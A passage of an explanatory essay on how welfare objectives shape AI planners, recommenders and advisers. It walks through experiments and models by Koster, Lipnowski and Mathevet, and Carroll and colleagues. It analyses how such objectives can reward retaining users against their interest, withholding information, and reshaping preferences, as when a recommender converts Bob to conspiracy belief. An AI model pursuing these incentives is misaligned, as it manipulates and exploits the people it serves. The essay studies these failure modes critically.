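As with FAIR, training took far more games than people could play. Koster and colleagues recorded 537 games with human players and trained neural networks to imitate the players. Each virtual player predicted one person's next return from the four current offers, the four previous returns and the size of the pool, and kept a memory of earlier rounds. The researchers then trained the planner on groups of four virtual players. The planner also had a memory, and in each round it divided the pool into five shares, one for each player and one that stayed in the pool.

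For comparison they wrote three simple rules. The equal rule offers every player a quarter of the pool. The proportional rule offers each player a share of the pool that matches her share of the money returned in the last round. The mixed rule averages the two. If R is the pool, cᵢ the amount that player i last returned and C the total that all four returned, her offer is

eᵢ = w·R/4 + (1 − w)·R·cᵢ/C,

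where w is 1 for the equal rule, 0.5 for the mixed rule and 0 for the proportional rule.

A player who returns nothing in one round still gets the same offer as everybody else under the equal rule. Under the proportional rule, she gets no offer in the next round, so she has nothing to return and never gets an offer again.

The first experiment had 640 players, with 40 groups under each rule and 40 under the planner. The table shows the share of games in which the pool lasted to round 40 and the Gini coefficient of the players' earnings, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same.

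| Who divided the pool | Pool lasted to round 40 | All four still receiving offers, among those games | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rule | 5% | All | About 0.1 |
| Mixed rule | 30% | All | About 0.1 |
| Proportional rule | 60% | None | Just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65% | 55% | Just over 0.2 |

Koster and colleagues report that total earnings were about 150% higher under the planner than under the proportional rule, which did best of the three rules. Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules mostly because the pool collapsed early, leaving everyone with roughly the same small sum.

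A planner can keep a pool full without changing how anyone behaves by giving money to people who already return it. The proportional rule seems to have worked largely this way, because at least one player had dropped out of the economy in every game that lasted. But selection is a poor explanation of the planner's results, because more than half of its surviving games still had all four players, and the pool hardly ever lasted under the equal rule, which also kept everyone in. Groups were assigned to treatments at random, so the planner very probably changed what people did. This comparison is cleaner than any in the FAIR experiment.

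The reason the planner kept so many people in is less obvious, because the objective doesn't require four players. One person who receives the whole pool and returns five sevenths of it keeps 57 units a round, as much as four people would keep between them. Koster and colleagues quote an old maxim from resource economics, "the monopolist is the conservationist's best friend".

Part of the reason is probably how people behave when they are alone. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes simulations in its supplement in which a lone virtual player returned more than the pool needed. Anything above 200 units is lost, so her caution lowered the total. When all four players were active under the planner, they returned close to the right amount. A pool that depends on one person also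 fails as soon as she stops returning money. The planner therefore included people only as far as doing so raised the total. When the researchers added a penalty for inequality to the score, simulated earnings became more equal and total earnings fell.

### Exclusion followed by a generous offer

The trained planner divided money more equally when the pool was full and more harshly when it was low. To check that pool size caused this, Koster and colleagues fed the planner false figures for the pool size in simulated games. When the figure was 90% too low, the planner divided the money much as the proportional rule would. When the figure was too high, the planner became more egalitarian.

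The most distinctive thing the planner learned was how to treat people who kept everything. It typically withheld offers from them for one to five rounds and then made them a more generous offer, "presumably to coax players back into the game", as Koster and colleagues put it. By contrast, such a player is permanently excluded under the proportional rule and never excluded under the equal rule. The researchers liken the planner's policy to forgiving strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player punishes a betrayal briefly and then cooperates again.

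To support the idea of coaxing, Koster and colleagues compared each offer with what the same player returned in the four rounds before it, in the same round, and in the four rounds after. Under the proportional rule, an offer depends entirely on the player's previous return. Under the planner, the link was strongest within the same round, where the offer comes first. They conclude that the planner's generosity prompted the returns, rather than the reverse.

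That goes a little further than the analysis allows. Nobody can return more than she receives, so larger offers make larger returns possible even if her habits haven't changed. A player who always sends back half will return 5 units from an offer of 10 and 20 from an offer of 40. The result does show that the planner was not simply paying people back for their last contribution. Showing coaxing would require evidence that people returned a larger *fraction* after a generous offer than they otherwise would have. This is likely, because the pool survived with all four players, but its survival doesn't separate the effect of the generous offer from that of the exclusion before it.

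According to the supplement, the planner also sometimes withheld offers from people who had just returned a sizeable sum, so its exclusions did not fit a simple pattern of punishment and forgiveness. The exclusion must have seemed arbitrary to these people.

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar leniency in a different experiment. The experiment placed 16 people on a network, and in every round each chose whether to pay 0.05 per neighbour to give each neighbour 0.1. A planner trained to maximise cooperation recommended which links to make or break, and the players could refuse. Groups began with cooperation rates of around 70%. After 15 rounds the rate was 77.7% with the planner, 61.2% with a hand-written rule that separated cooperators from defectors, and 42.8% in networks that never changed. The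 trained planner moved defectors into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators. At the start it sent the average defector 1.4 recommendations a round to connect with cooperators, compared with 0.9 in the last four rounds, and it increasingly recommended cutting links between defectors and cooperators as the game went on. Defectors never earned less on average than cooperators. An objective that counts future cooperation gives a planner a reason to keep people involved who contribute nothing now but may cooperate later.

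### A rule that players could understand

Koster and colleagues then tried to capture the planner's policy in a rule simple enough to explain. They kept the formula for the three simple rules but made w depend on the pool: w = (R/200)²². They chose the exponent by testing many values on virtual players. Because the exponent is so high, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. With 190 units in the pool, it divides about a third of them equally, and someone who returned nothing last time gets about 15 units. With 150 units, she gets less than a tenth of one unit. Players could return only whole units, so she could not rejoin the economy until the pool was large enough for a bigger offer.

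Groups of new players earned similar totals under the simple rule and the planner, and both totals were higher than under the proportional rule. The simple rule produced less inequality than the planner. The researchers then trained a second planner on more data and compared it with the simple rule, testing each in 80 groups. Groups earned more in total under this planner, again with more inequality. Yet players clearly preferred the simple rule, rating it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again.

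The comparison was slightly uneven because the players were told more about the simple rule than about the planner. Players under the rule read that nearly everyone gets something when the pool is large, and that the money goes mainly to those who returned most when it is small. Players under the planner learned only that it aimed to make them all as much money as possible. Players may have preferred the rule because of how it worked, because it led to less inequality, or just because someone had explained it. But this information gap is hard to avoid, because nobody can explain in a few sentences what a neural network with a memory will do.

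Players were willing to give up a little of the group's earnings for a manager they understood and thought fair, but a planner that maximises earnings gets no credit for either quality. This kind of influence also need not be covert. The simple rule openly rewards players for returning money, and it worked about as well as the opaque version.

The planner became more effective as people grew familiar with it, which suggests that it did not succeed only because they had no time to see through it. In a last experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule, even though the instructions for the proportional rule now included how much each player could keep without shrinking the pool.

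### Votes as the score

If players care about more than money, a designer could ask them which planner they prefer. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a planner to win players' votes. In each round, one of four players received 10 coins and the other three received between 2 and 10 each. The players chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and the planner divided the enlarged fund among them. Each group played ten rounds under the planner and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use for a final, paid set of rounds.

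The planner won 66.2% of votes against an equal split of the fund and 60.8% against a rule that returned each player's own contribution plus its growth. It won 54.5% against a rule that paid people according to the fraction of their coins they had contributed, though the two did not reliably differ under the most unequal starting conditions. It also won 62.4% of votes against human referees, who had about an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote they won.

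In training, the planner was scored on modelled votes rather than actual ones. The researchers had found that a player's vote depended mostly on her payouts relative to the coins she started with, so in their model the probability that she would choose the planner rose with the difference in those relative payouts. One extra coin is half of what a player with 2 coins started with, but only a tenth for a player with 10. An extra coin therefore raised that probability more for poorer players, which helps to explain why the planner favoured them.

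Koster and colleagues trained another planner on simulated players who cared only about their own returns, and it learned to pay out mainly to the three poorer players. With real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing and everybody lost, including the three whose votes the policy was supposed to win. The more popular planner kept the rich player contributing, and it returned almost nothing to people who put in less than about half of their coins. A planner trained to win votes is therefore rewarded for changing what people do, because there is nothing to distribute unless they contribute.

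The vote removes the reward for a longer game. Each player votes once, after a fixed number of rounds, so more rounds would not give the planner more votes. Because players compare the planner with a rival, they can also vote for something else if they prefer it, a preference that total earnings do not measure.

A majority may also use its votes against a minority, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge. They reject any suggestion that their work supports an "AI government". Because the simulated votes depended only on payouts, training could not reward the planner for being easy to understand. The researchers instead made it easy to understand by giving it no memory, so its whole policy fits on a two-dimensional chart.

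### Counting people only while they stay

In the common-pool game, a player whom the planner shut out was still at her screen, waiting for the next offer. At least one player did quit in about 10% of games, but Koster and colleagues excluded those games from both the training data and the analysis. Their virtual players therefore never quit, and the planner could not learn anything about preventing it. The experiment shows that a welfare objective can produce a policy that brings people back into an economy, but it does not show what such an objective does when people are free to leave the game.

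*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) models that situation. A recommender offers a user one article at a time. If she clicks, the recommender earns 1 point and she stays for the next article. If she doesn't, it earns nothing and she may leave for good. Its score is the total number of clicks before she leaves, and its choice of articles affects how long she stays.

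In the simplest case all users are alike and the recommender always offers the same category. Let p be the probability of a click and d the probability that a user leaves after an article she does not click on. The expected score is then

p / ((1 − p)·d).

Suppose she always leaves after an article that doesn't interest her, so d = 1. With p = 0.5 the expected score is 1, and with p = 0.6 it is 1.5. Articles that are 20% more likely to please her raise the score by 50%, because she also stays longer. Now suppose she likes a second category less, with p = 0.4, but leaves after a dull article in it only half the time, so d = 0.5. The expected score is 1.33, which is higher than for the better-liked category at p = 0.5. To maximize the score, the recommender should therefore give her articles from the category she enjoys less, because she is less likely to leave after a bad one.

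Clicks serve the recommender's interest rather than the user's, but Ben-Porat and colleagues note that the model stays the same if the score is the user's own utility, measured for example by the number of articles she reads. Calling the reward welfare does not change which policy is best, because either score counts good things only while she is there.

The same problem arises in programs that don't deal with people. When a program learns a task by imitating an expert, the training procedure gives it a reward at each step and often mistakenly treats whatever follows the end of an attempt as worth zero. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for such procedures, includes one in which the program can either move back and forth between two states or enter a third that ends the attempt. The program should keep moving if every step earns +1 and stop at once if every step earns −1. A procedure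 with a built-in bias towards long or short attempts will do well on one version and badly on the other. In the experiments of *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), programs whose rewards were always positive failed to learn their tasks and used up all the available time on every attempt, because finishing would have ended the rewards.

A pain clinic scored on how little total pain its patients report has an incentive to lose patients, because a patient who gives up and goes home reports no more pain. When everyone who has left counts as zero, a service is rewarded for keeping people only if its score totals benefits rather than harms.

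### Welfare inside and outside the service

In an invented example, a person's welfare is 3 units a week while she uses a service and would be 4 without it. Perhaps the service is a pleasant companion that takes up evenings she would otherwise spend with friends. The designers want her total welfare to be high, but they can record it only while she is using the service, so their count leaves out her welfare after she stops.

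If she stays for a year, they record 52 × 3 = 156 units. If she leaves after 10 weeks, they record 30, so her departure looks like a loss of 126 units. But she gets 4 units a week after leaving, which brings her actual total for the year to 30 + 42 × 4 = 198, or 42 more than if she had stayed.

More generally, let s be her weekly welfare with the service, o her weekly welfare without it, k the number of weeks she stays and N the number of weeks in the period. The recorded total is s·k, which rises with every week she stays as long as s is above zero. Her actual total is

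s·k + o·(N − k) = o·N + (s − o)·k.

This rises with k only if s is greater than o. So once the designers count her whole life, the objective no longer rewards keeping her, and the best policy is to let her go or even help her leave.

If her life without the service is worth only 2 units a week, the actual total rises with k. Staying for the year gives her 156 units, while leaving after 10 weeks gives her 30 + 42 × 2 = 114. The objective still rewards keeping her, but this time staying is in her interest. A good physiotherapist hopes patients will keep up their exercises for the same reason.

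The table shows how much the total rises under each way of counting if she stays for those last 42 weeks. It also includes a company that counts only the one unit it charges for each week of use.

| What the objective counts | Life without the service is worth 4 | Life without the service is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare recorded during use | +126 | +126 |
| Welfare over the whole year | −42 | +42 |
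| Fees | +42 | +42 |

Counting welfare over the whole year is hard because the people the designers most need to know about have left and no longer answer questions. Designers could instead score the service on average welfare per week of use, which is 3 however long she stays. That removes the reward for keeping her, but it rewards losing anyone whose average is low. If one user is at 5 and another at 3, losing the second raises the average from 4 to 5, even if that user would be at 2 without the service.

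Another shortcut is to subtract an estimate of o from each week's score, so that the service scores s − o. With an estimate of 4, it loses a unit for every week she stays, as it should. But o can change. If her friends stop inviting her because she never comes, life without the service may fall from 4 to 2. If the estimate is made after that, the service gains a unit a week instead of losing one, so it scores better for having made her alternatives worse. The estimate has to come from the inaction baseline, the life she would have had if the service had never influenced her. The recorded total has a similar flaw, since worse alternatives keep her from leaving. When the designers count her actual welfare over the whole year, damaging her friendships never raises the score by itself, and it lowers the score in any week she spends without the service.

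Sometimes retention also stops raising the total without any correction. If a clinic has a waiting list and the next patient would benefit just as much, a departure doesn't lower the clinic's recorded total. The incentive to retain people is strongest where a service can take on any number of them, as most software can, because nobody has to leave to make room.

### How this differs from commercial pressure

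Companies have a more familiar reason to keep people using their products, since they earn money from subscriptions or advertising. In the example, the fee rewards the company for another week of use whether her alternative is worth 4 or 2. It would do so even if the service made her miserable, as long as she kept paying. The well-meaning designers, by contrast, would have a reason to let her go if her recorded welfare fell below zero.

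The remedies also differ. A charity that provides a free service can still have a reason to hold on to people if it reports only the good it does among current users. Better reporting would remove that reason, and the charity has no motive to resist it. A company's revenue could still rise with every week of use even if it adopted the same reporting. To become indifferent to how long people stay, the company would have to change what it charges for.

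An objective that rewards profit and one that rewards users' total welfare are hard to tell apart from outside, because both can favour the same policies. A chatbot might discourage people from ending a conversation because its makers profit from long conversations or because they trained it on a total of users' satisfaction. If the makers start to count how people fare after leaving, a chatbot trained on welfare should stop holding back those who would do better elsewhere, while one trained on fees has no reason to change.

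## When telling people less raises their welfare

A program scored on total welfare can gain by changing how people act or by keeping them involved. Now suppose an adviser wants only what is good for the person she advises, by that person's own standards, and cannot change those standards. She controls only what the person learns. In standard economics, she should tell the whole truth, because a better informed person makes better decisions. This result goes back to David Blackwell in 1953. *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience* (Lipnowski and Mathevet, 2018) studies when a benevolent adviser should tell less than the whole truth.

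Blackwell's result assumes that information matters to a person only as an aid to her own choices. It can fail if her beliefs themselves please or hurt her, if she lacks the self-control to act as she thinks best, or if her welfare depends on how other people respond to what they know.

### Dread and the shape of its cost

Suppose a doctor knows whether a patient has an untreatable illness, but the patient knows only that the probability is 0.5. Dread lowers her welfare by the square of the probability she assigns to being ill. If the doctor says nothing, the loss is 0.25. If the doctor always tells the truth, the loss is 1 when she is ill and 0 when she is not, or 0.5 on average. Silence is better because bad news would add 0.75 to the loss and good news would remove only 0.25.

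The doctor can't improve on this by making the outlook seem brighter. If the patient knows the doctor's policy and reasons correctly, her beliefs must average 0.5 under any policy. The doctor controls only how widely they spread around that average. A vague test that moves her belief to 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability would lower her welfare by 0.3125 on average, more than saying nothing but less than telling her the truth.

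Suppose instead that the patient's dread equals the square root of the probability. Her dread is then about 0.71 if the doctor stays silent and 0.5 on average if he tells the truth, so a kind doctor tells her everything. If dread equals the probability itself, both policies give 0.5. Lipnowski and Mathevet state the general rule in a 2015 draft, in terms of the utility a person gets from each belief when she makes the best use of it. The adviser should reveal everything if that utility is a convex function of her beliefs, meaning that its graph curves upwards, and nothing if it is concave. Utility is concave when dread is the square of the probability, because dread enters utility with a minus sign.

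The inaction baseline is what would happen if the adviser did nothing. Against this baseline, a doctor who stays silent does not influence the patient, because the patient's beliefs stay the same. Oddly, the objective therefore creates an incentive to influence a patient who wants to know, but no incentive to influence one who is better off not knowing. Withholding information counts as influence only when the patient would otherwise have found out, for instance from a laboratory letter.

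Most medical news is also of some use. Lipnowski and Mathevet imagine someone about to give a talk who could find out whether his slides contain embarrassing typos. He may prefer not to know if he doesn't have his laptop, because he could only worry about them. But if he has his laptop and can correct the typos, he wants to know, even though he dislikes the news just as much.

The same trade-off appears if the illness becomes treatable. Suppose that untreated illness lowers welfare by a further 2 units, and that treatment prevents this but lowers welfare by 0.64 for anyone treated, ill or not. Dread does the same harm as before. A patient who hears nothing has the treatment, for a total loss of 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89. If the doctor tells the truth, only ill patients are treated and the average loss is 0.32 + 0.5 = 0.82, so the truth is now better than silence.

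But the doctor can do better still by clearing only three quarters of the healthy patients and recommending treatment to everyone else. Out of 200 patients, 75 learn that they are well and lose no welfare. The other 125, of whom 100 are ill, each put their chance of being ill at 0.8. Each loses 0.64 from the treatment and another 0.64 from dread, so the average loss over all 200 is 0.80. The gain over telling the truth is small, and it requires the doctor to recommend treatment to 25 people who don't need it.

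Economists who study medical tests reach policies of this form. In *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information* (2018), the best test typically gives either a precise good result or an imprecise bad one that leaves room for hope. Lipnowski and Mathevet find the same for a patient who, past a certain point, can do nothing useful with worse news. They also prove that if someone dislikes information for its own sake, the adviser only needs to recommend an action. For example, a doctor can tell a patient to change his diet without explaining what the blood test showed.

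### Why silence can give the news away

In the first example, silence kept average dread at only 0.25 because the doctor stayed silent in every case. Suppose the doctor sees from the file that the patient is well. Telling her would reduce her dread from 0.25 to 0, so a kind doctor will want to tell her. But if the doctor tells every healthy patient, the others can infer from the silence that they are ill, and their dread rises to 1. Average dread is then 0.5, the same as if the doctor had told everyone the truth.

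Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, model this problem. In the account that Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005) give in *New Developments in Physician Agency*, a patient is waiting for an operation that may carry a low or a high risk. Let p be the probability she assigns to the low-risk operation. If she would rather not know, her feelings while she waits are worth

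ap − b(p − ½)².

The first term is the comfort of good prospects. The second is her dislike of certainty in either direction, and its sign is reversed for a patient who wants to know. Ideally, the doctor would inform only the patient who wants to know. But if a is large enough compared with b, good news makes even the reluctant patient feel better, so the doctor passes it on and silence comes to mean bad news. In equilibrium, the doctor tells both kinds of patient everything, even though a patient in this model can prove to the doctor that she would rather not know.

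*Emotional Agency* (Kőszegi, 2006) extends the result to news that ranges from good to bad in many steps. If the patient knows that the doctor has the results, the doctor reveals the best possible news, which makes silence look a little worse. The next best news is then worth revealing too, and so on down to the worst. This unravelling stops early if the doctor might not have any results. Suppose that in the untreatable case results arrive only half the time. The doctor reports good results and hides bad ones, and a patient who hears nothing puts her chance of illness at two thirds. The average cost is about 0.33, compared with 0.375 if the doctor passed on every result that arrived and 0.25 if the doctor never passed on any.

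Even a doctor who can only recommend a treatment, without proving anything, reveals something about the patient's prognosis. In Kőszegi's example, aggressive treatment for advanced cancer makes sense only if the patient has a reasonable hope of survival, so recommending it gives hope. A kind doctor therefore recommends it too often. Patients understand this and take less comfort from the recommendation, and some get the wrong treatment. Even though the doctor's objective is the patient's welfare, that welfare is lower on average the more it depends on the patient's feelings.

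The doctor needs a policy fixed before the news arrives. Lipnowski and Mathevet assume one throughout and give two reasons this can be realistic. A regulator may write the disclosure rules without knowing any particular case. Or the law may give patients a right to their results, so that the doctor decides only which tests to order. A doctor who doesn't trust herself to keep good news quiet can then decline to run the test. Kőszegi argues that officials at the US Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 2001 would issue informative warnings too rarely, for fear of alarming people, and that the department partly avoided this by keeping its warning level high even when it had little sign of danger.

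A trained program also has a policy before it meets a given patient, but training may have produced a bad one. If the patients in training still treat silence as neutral, passing on only good news scores best. Healthy patients feel no dread and the others feel a dread of 0.25, for an average of 0.125. No policy can bring average dread that low once patients understand it. The loss will appear in the score only if training continues after patients have learned what silence means.

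### Ignorance as a substitute for self-control

Even someone who doesn't fear any news may be better off without it if she can't rely on herself to stick to a plan. Suppose a drink gives a woman pleasure worth 1 now and harms her later. When she plans her week, she gives the harm its full weight, but when the drink is in front of her, she gives it only half. She knows the harm is either 1.5 or 3.5, with equal probability.

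When she plans, she would refuse the drink whether the harm is 1.5 or 3.5, because both exceed the pleasure of 1. If she doesn't know which it is, she expects a harm of 2.5. At the bar she counts only half of that, 1.25, which still exceeds the pleasure, so she refuses. If an adviser tells her that the harm is 1.5, she counts it as 0.75 and drinks, which leaves her 0.5 worse off by the standard she used for her plan. If the adviser tells her that it is 3.5, she refuses as she would have anyway, so the information can only hurt her.

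If the possible harms were instead 0.5 and 4.5, she would still refuse the drink without the information. But a harm of 0.5 is worth accepting even by the standard of her plan, so an adviser who shares her interests should tell her when the harm is that low. The adviser should withhold reassurance only when it would tempt her to drink even though the harm is too high to justify the drink by that standard.

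In Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, a person with this kind of inconsistency withholds information from herself. She can learn for free how much a good will affect her later welfare, but at some beliefs she chooses to stop learning. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that every equilibrium with such ignorance is better than the one in which she learns everything, and that it leaves none of her successive selves worse off. They model a single person, but an adviser who shared her interests would have the same reason to stop informing her.

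Temptation can lower a person's welfare even when he resists it. Lipnowski and Mathevet describe a client who can invest his money or spend it on a holiday in Hawaii, where the weather has a 60% chance of being perfect. Investing is the sensible choice in any weather, but perfect weather tempts him, and resisting takes effort. If investing is worth 0.5 to his sensible side, his welfare under their formulas is 0.3 when the adviser says nothing and 0.2 when she always reports the forecast. It is 0.4 if she recommends the holiday in a third of the cases when the weather will be perfect, and investing in all others. When she recommends the holiday, he goes, so he has no temptation to resist. When she recommends investing, he thinks the weather is equally likely to be perfect or bad, and at those odds the holiday no longer tempts him.

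How much she should tell him also depends on what the information is about. If she knew something about the return on the investment, she should tell him all of it, because it would help him decide sensibly without tempting him.

People also use ignorance to avoid following their own plans. *Strategic Self-Ignorance* reports that 58% of people in an experiment with restaurant-style meals ignored free calorie information, and that this led those at risk to eat significantly more. Not knowing the calories gave them an excuse to do so. An adviser who withholds information to protect someone's self-control needs to know whether ignorance makes that person more or less cautious.

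### Hiding posts so that people act alike

In the examples so far, only one person's choices count. Chitiva and Hernández (2026), in *Platform-Induced Coordination*, study a social media platform that decides which users see which posts. It can't alter a post or change what users want. Each user chooses how to act, for example how actively to take part in a campaign, and has an ideal action that depends on her political leaning and on the mood of everyone's posts taken together. She also wants to act like other people. Her loss is

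(1 − α) × (distance from her ideal)² + α × (average squared distance from the others),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of acting alike.

In one example, Chitiva and Hernández compare the sixteen possible feeds that depend only on the leanings of a post's author and its reader. Three users lean left, three lean right, and α is one half. Total welfare is highest when each side sees only the other side's posts. It is −0.597, compared with −0.635 when everyone sees everything, and all six users gain equally. They are worse informed and act further from their ideals, which lowers total welfare by about 0.072, but reading only the other side moves the two groups closer together, which raises it by about 0.110.

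In another example, five users have one leaning, the sixth has the other, and hiding the sixth user's posts raises total welfare. The users expect the population to be evenly split, so the five hold back to fit in with more opponents than they actually have. When they can't see the sixth user's posts, they overestimate how much the general mood favours them and hold back less, which brings them closer to their ideals. Each of the five gains 0.17 and the sixth loses 0.71, so a platform that maximises total welfare would hide her posts. The gain in total welfare disappears if welfare is averaged over all the populations that might have occurred, so it depends on the platform knowing that this one is lopsided.

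Both results depend on users wanting to act alike; otherwise, showing everything is best. They also depend on users treating the posts they see as a fair sample and inferring nothing about what the platform has hidden. Chitiva and Hernández consider this assumption natural for a large platform, where nobody can see the algorithm. But the platform's users are systematically mistaken, whereas the doctor's patient knows the doctor's policy and has beliefs that are right on average. Chitiva and Hernández don't claim that the gains would remain if users understood how the feed worked.

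### Choosing not to know

People often prefer not to know, so an adviser who withholds information may be doing what they would have asked for. Many patients avoid precise genetic tests, as *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information* notes. If a patient asks her doctor not to tell her something, the doctor follows her decision by staying silent.

Asking her also helps the doctor learn whether her dread grows with the square of the probability or with its square root, which he can't observe himself. If it grows with the square root, staying silent leaves her about 0.21 worse off than telling her the truth would. If she agrees to a rule before anyone knows the result, and the doctor keeps to it, she can't infer the result from his silence. But a rule of telling her only good news wouldn't work, because she would infer bad news whenever he was silent.

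She could agree to a less precise test instead. In *Medical tests with less fear* (2018), Nora Szech, one of the economists who proposed such tests, explains that a laboratory can make a test less precise by randomising how it evaluates the sample. A doctor who never receives the exact result can't be tempted to share it. Szech sees no legal or ethical obstacle to such tests in Germany, and argues that they are needed when hardly anyone dares to take the precise ones. *Information Greenhouse* (2024) studies a doctor who chooses a rule for what he will disclose, so that a patient who avoids tests will accept one. His objective is her survival, so she has more reason to ask how he chose the rule than if it were designed for her peace of mind.

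Consent to not being told is weaker evidence of welfare when people misjudge how they would cope with the news. Golman told the American Association for Physician Leadership, in a discussion of Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disorder, that people often fail to foresee that they will recover from bad news, and that knowing helps them make decisions about money and having children. A patient who asks not to be told may therefore be overestimating her future dread, and the news can be useful to her even if her illness is untreatable.

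Fifty years ago, doctors commonly kept a diagnosis of terminal cancer from the patient (Cox and Fritz, 2025, *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry*). Whether this was permissible is a separate question from whether it spared patients distress.

If the platform asked users to agree, asking would change the outcome. A user who agreed to see only the other side's posts would know that the posts were not a fair sample, and once she allowed for that, the two groups might no longer move together. The silenced user in the lopsided group has no reason to agree.

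## When welfare depends on wants that can be changed

The benevolent adviser could change what a person knew but not her standards, so "better for her" had a fixed meaning. A recommender or chatbot that someone uses for months may also change what she enjoys and values. Her earlier and later selves may then disagree about the same treatment, as Alice's did about the fast food. An instruction to maximise her welfare is incomplete in that case because it doesn't specify which of them is right.

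The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2019 that a system that simply maximises the satisfaction of people's future preferences can do better by making those preferences easier to satisfy. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) draws a similar lesson for economics, that people's choices are not always independent evidence of their welfare, because a system may satisfy wants that it helped to create. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, built a formal model of the problem in the paper in which Alice appears.

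### A different evaluation for each state of mind

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a model called a Markov decision process, in which one reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, one for each state of mind. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world, s.
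- A is the set of actions, a, that the system can take.
- Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, θ.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person gives to that step when she is in cognitive state θ.

A person in one cognitive state can also score steps that happen while she is in another. For example, Alice today can rate an assistant that brings burgers to a future Alice who no longer minds them, and her rating may differ from future Alice's.

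In practice, R_θ is what the best available method of learning people's evaluations would produce if applied to a person in state θ. Such methods pick up more than lasting preferences. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want her assistant to serve another, and a crude method will record this as a new preference. Carroll and colleagues would rather not call it a new preference, but they doubt that any method can cleanly separate preferences from moods, appetites and mistaken beliefs. The results also depend on how researchers phrase their questions. *Constructive Alignment* cites the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than the equivalent death rate.

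To find her true preferences and use those throughout, designers would need either a correct model of every bias in what she tells them or a way to question her under ideal conditions. Carroll and colleagues think neither is achievable, and note that the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal judge would have to be omniscient.

A single reward function that treats her state of mind as one more fact about the world would be simpler, but writing it still requires deciding whose evaluation counts. If a step changes her from θ to θ′, someone has to decide whether θ, θ′ or some other state should score that step. The usual choice is θ, the state she is in before the change, but it isn't obviously the right one.

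### When no policy suits every self

A policy is optimal for θ if it has the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach under some policy.

A change of mind creates ambiguity only when the changed person would want the system to act differently. Someone who likes jazz now and would love it later wants a music service to play jazz in either state, so this change creates no ambiguity.

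Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have chosen a way of scoring whole histories, they can always turn the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process, at worst by making the full history part of the state. Standard training methods can therefore handle changing preferences in principle, but the proof doesn't help designers choose how to score the histories.

Philosophers worked on that choice long before anyone applied it to machines. One of the paper's examples comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life if he became one. An assistant that acted on his earlier wishes would make his later self miserable. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is about how to decide when one's values will change. Carroll and colleagues cite both books in suggesting that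 there may be no single correct answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and disputes the assumption that preferences adequately represent people's values.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, Bob can be in one of two cognitive states. In his natural state, he wants nothing to do with conspiracy theories and would not want a system to show them to him even if he came to believe them. If the system shows him conspiracy content, he becomes a believer by the next step and wants to see it always. If the system then does nothing for a step, he returns to his natural state.

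| Bob's state when he judges | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

The scores for conspiracy content come from Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob. The scores for doing nothing come from their personal trainer example, which they describe as mathematically identical.

Suppose the system's score for each step is the one Bob would give at that moment. The objective is then the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where θₜ is his state at step t. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. It seems respectful because each step is scored by how Bob feels about it as it happens.

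Bob starts in his natural state, so the first exposure scores −100. It also makes him a believer, so every later exposure scores +100. Over H steps, constant exposure scores −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200, while doing nothing scores 10H.

| Number of steps | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracy content throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

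From three steps onwards, turning Bob into a believer is the best policy. This threshold is the same for any score from 0 up to 33 for leaving natural Bob alone. The best policy also never pauses, because Bob the believer would score a paused step at −100 instead of +100. He would then recover his old opinions and have to go through another unpleasant first exposure.

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning have an objective much like this one, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Clicks are a poor measure of welfare, but Bob's example doesn't depend on using a poor measure. Even if his scores were sincere reports of how he feels, the objective would still reward converting him.

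A system can also change what someone wants without persuasion, by limiting what she can do. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person making soup in the video game *Overcooked*. At first she enjoys only delivering finished soups, but whichever task she does becomes more enjoyable to her. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so someone who enjoys carrying onions can get three points of enjoyment per soup, compared with one for someone who enjoys carrying plates. A robot that maximises her enjoyment can increase it by blocking the plates until she gives up and carries onions.

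The paper's appendix gives a case in which the objective rewards influence even though the person unambiguously prefers inaction, both before and after being influenced. She initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing her nine times and stopping at the last step earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system gains by putting her in a state in which she scores everything higher, including the influence she doesn't want.

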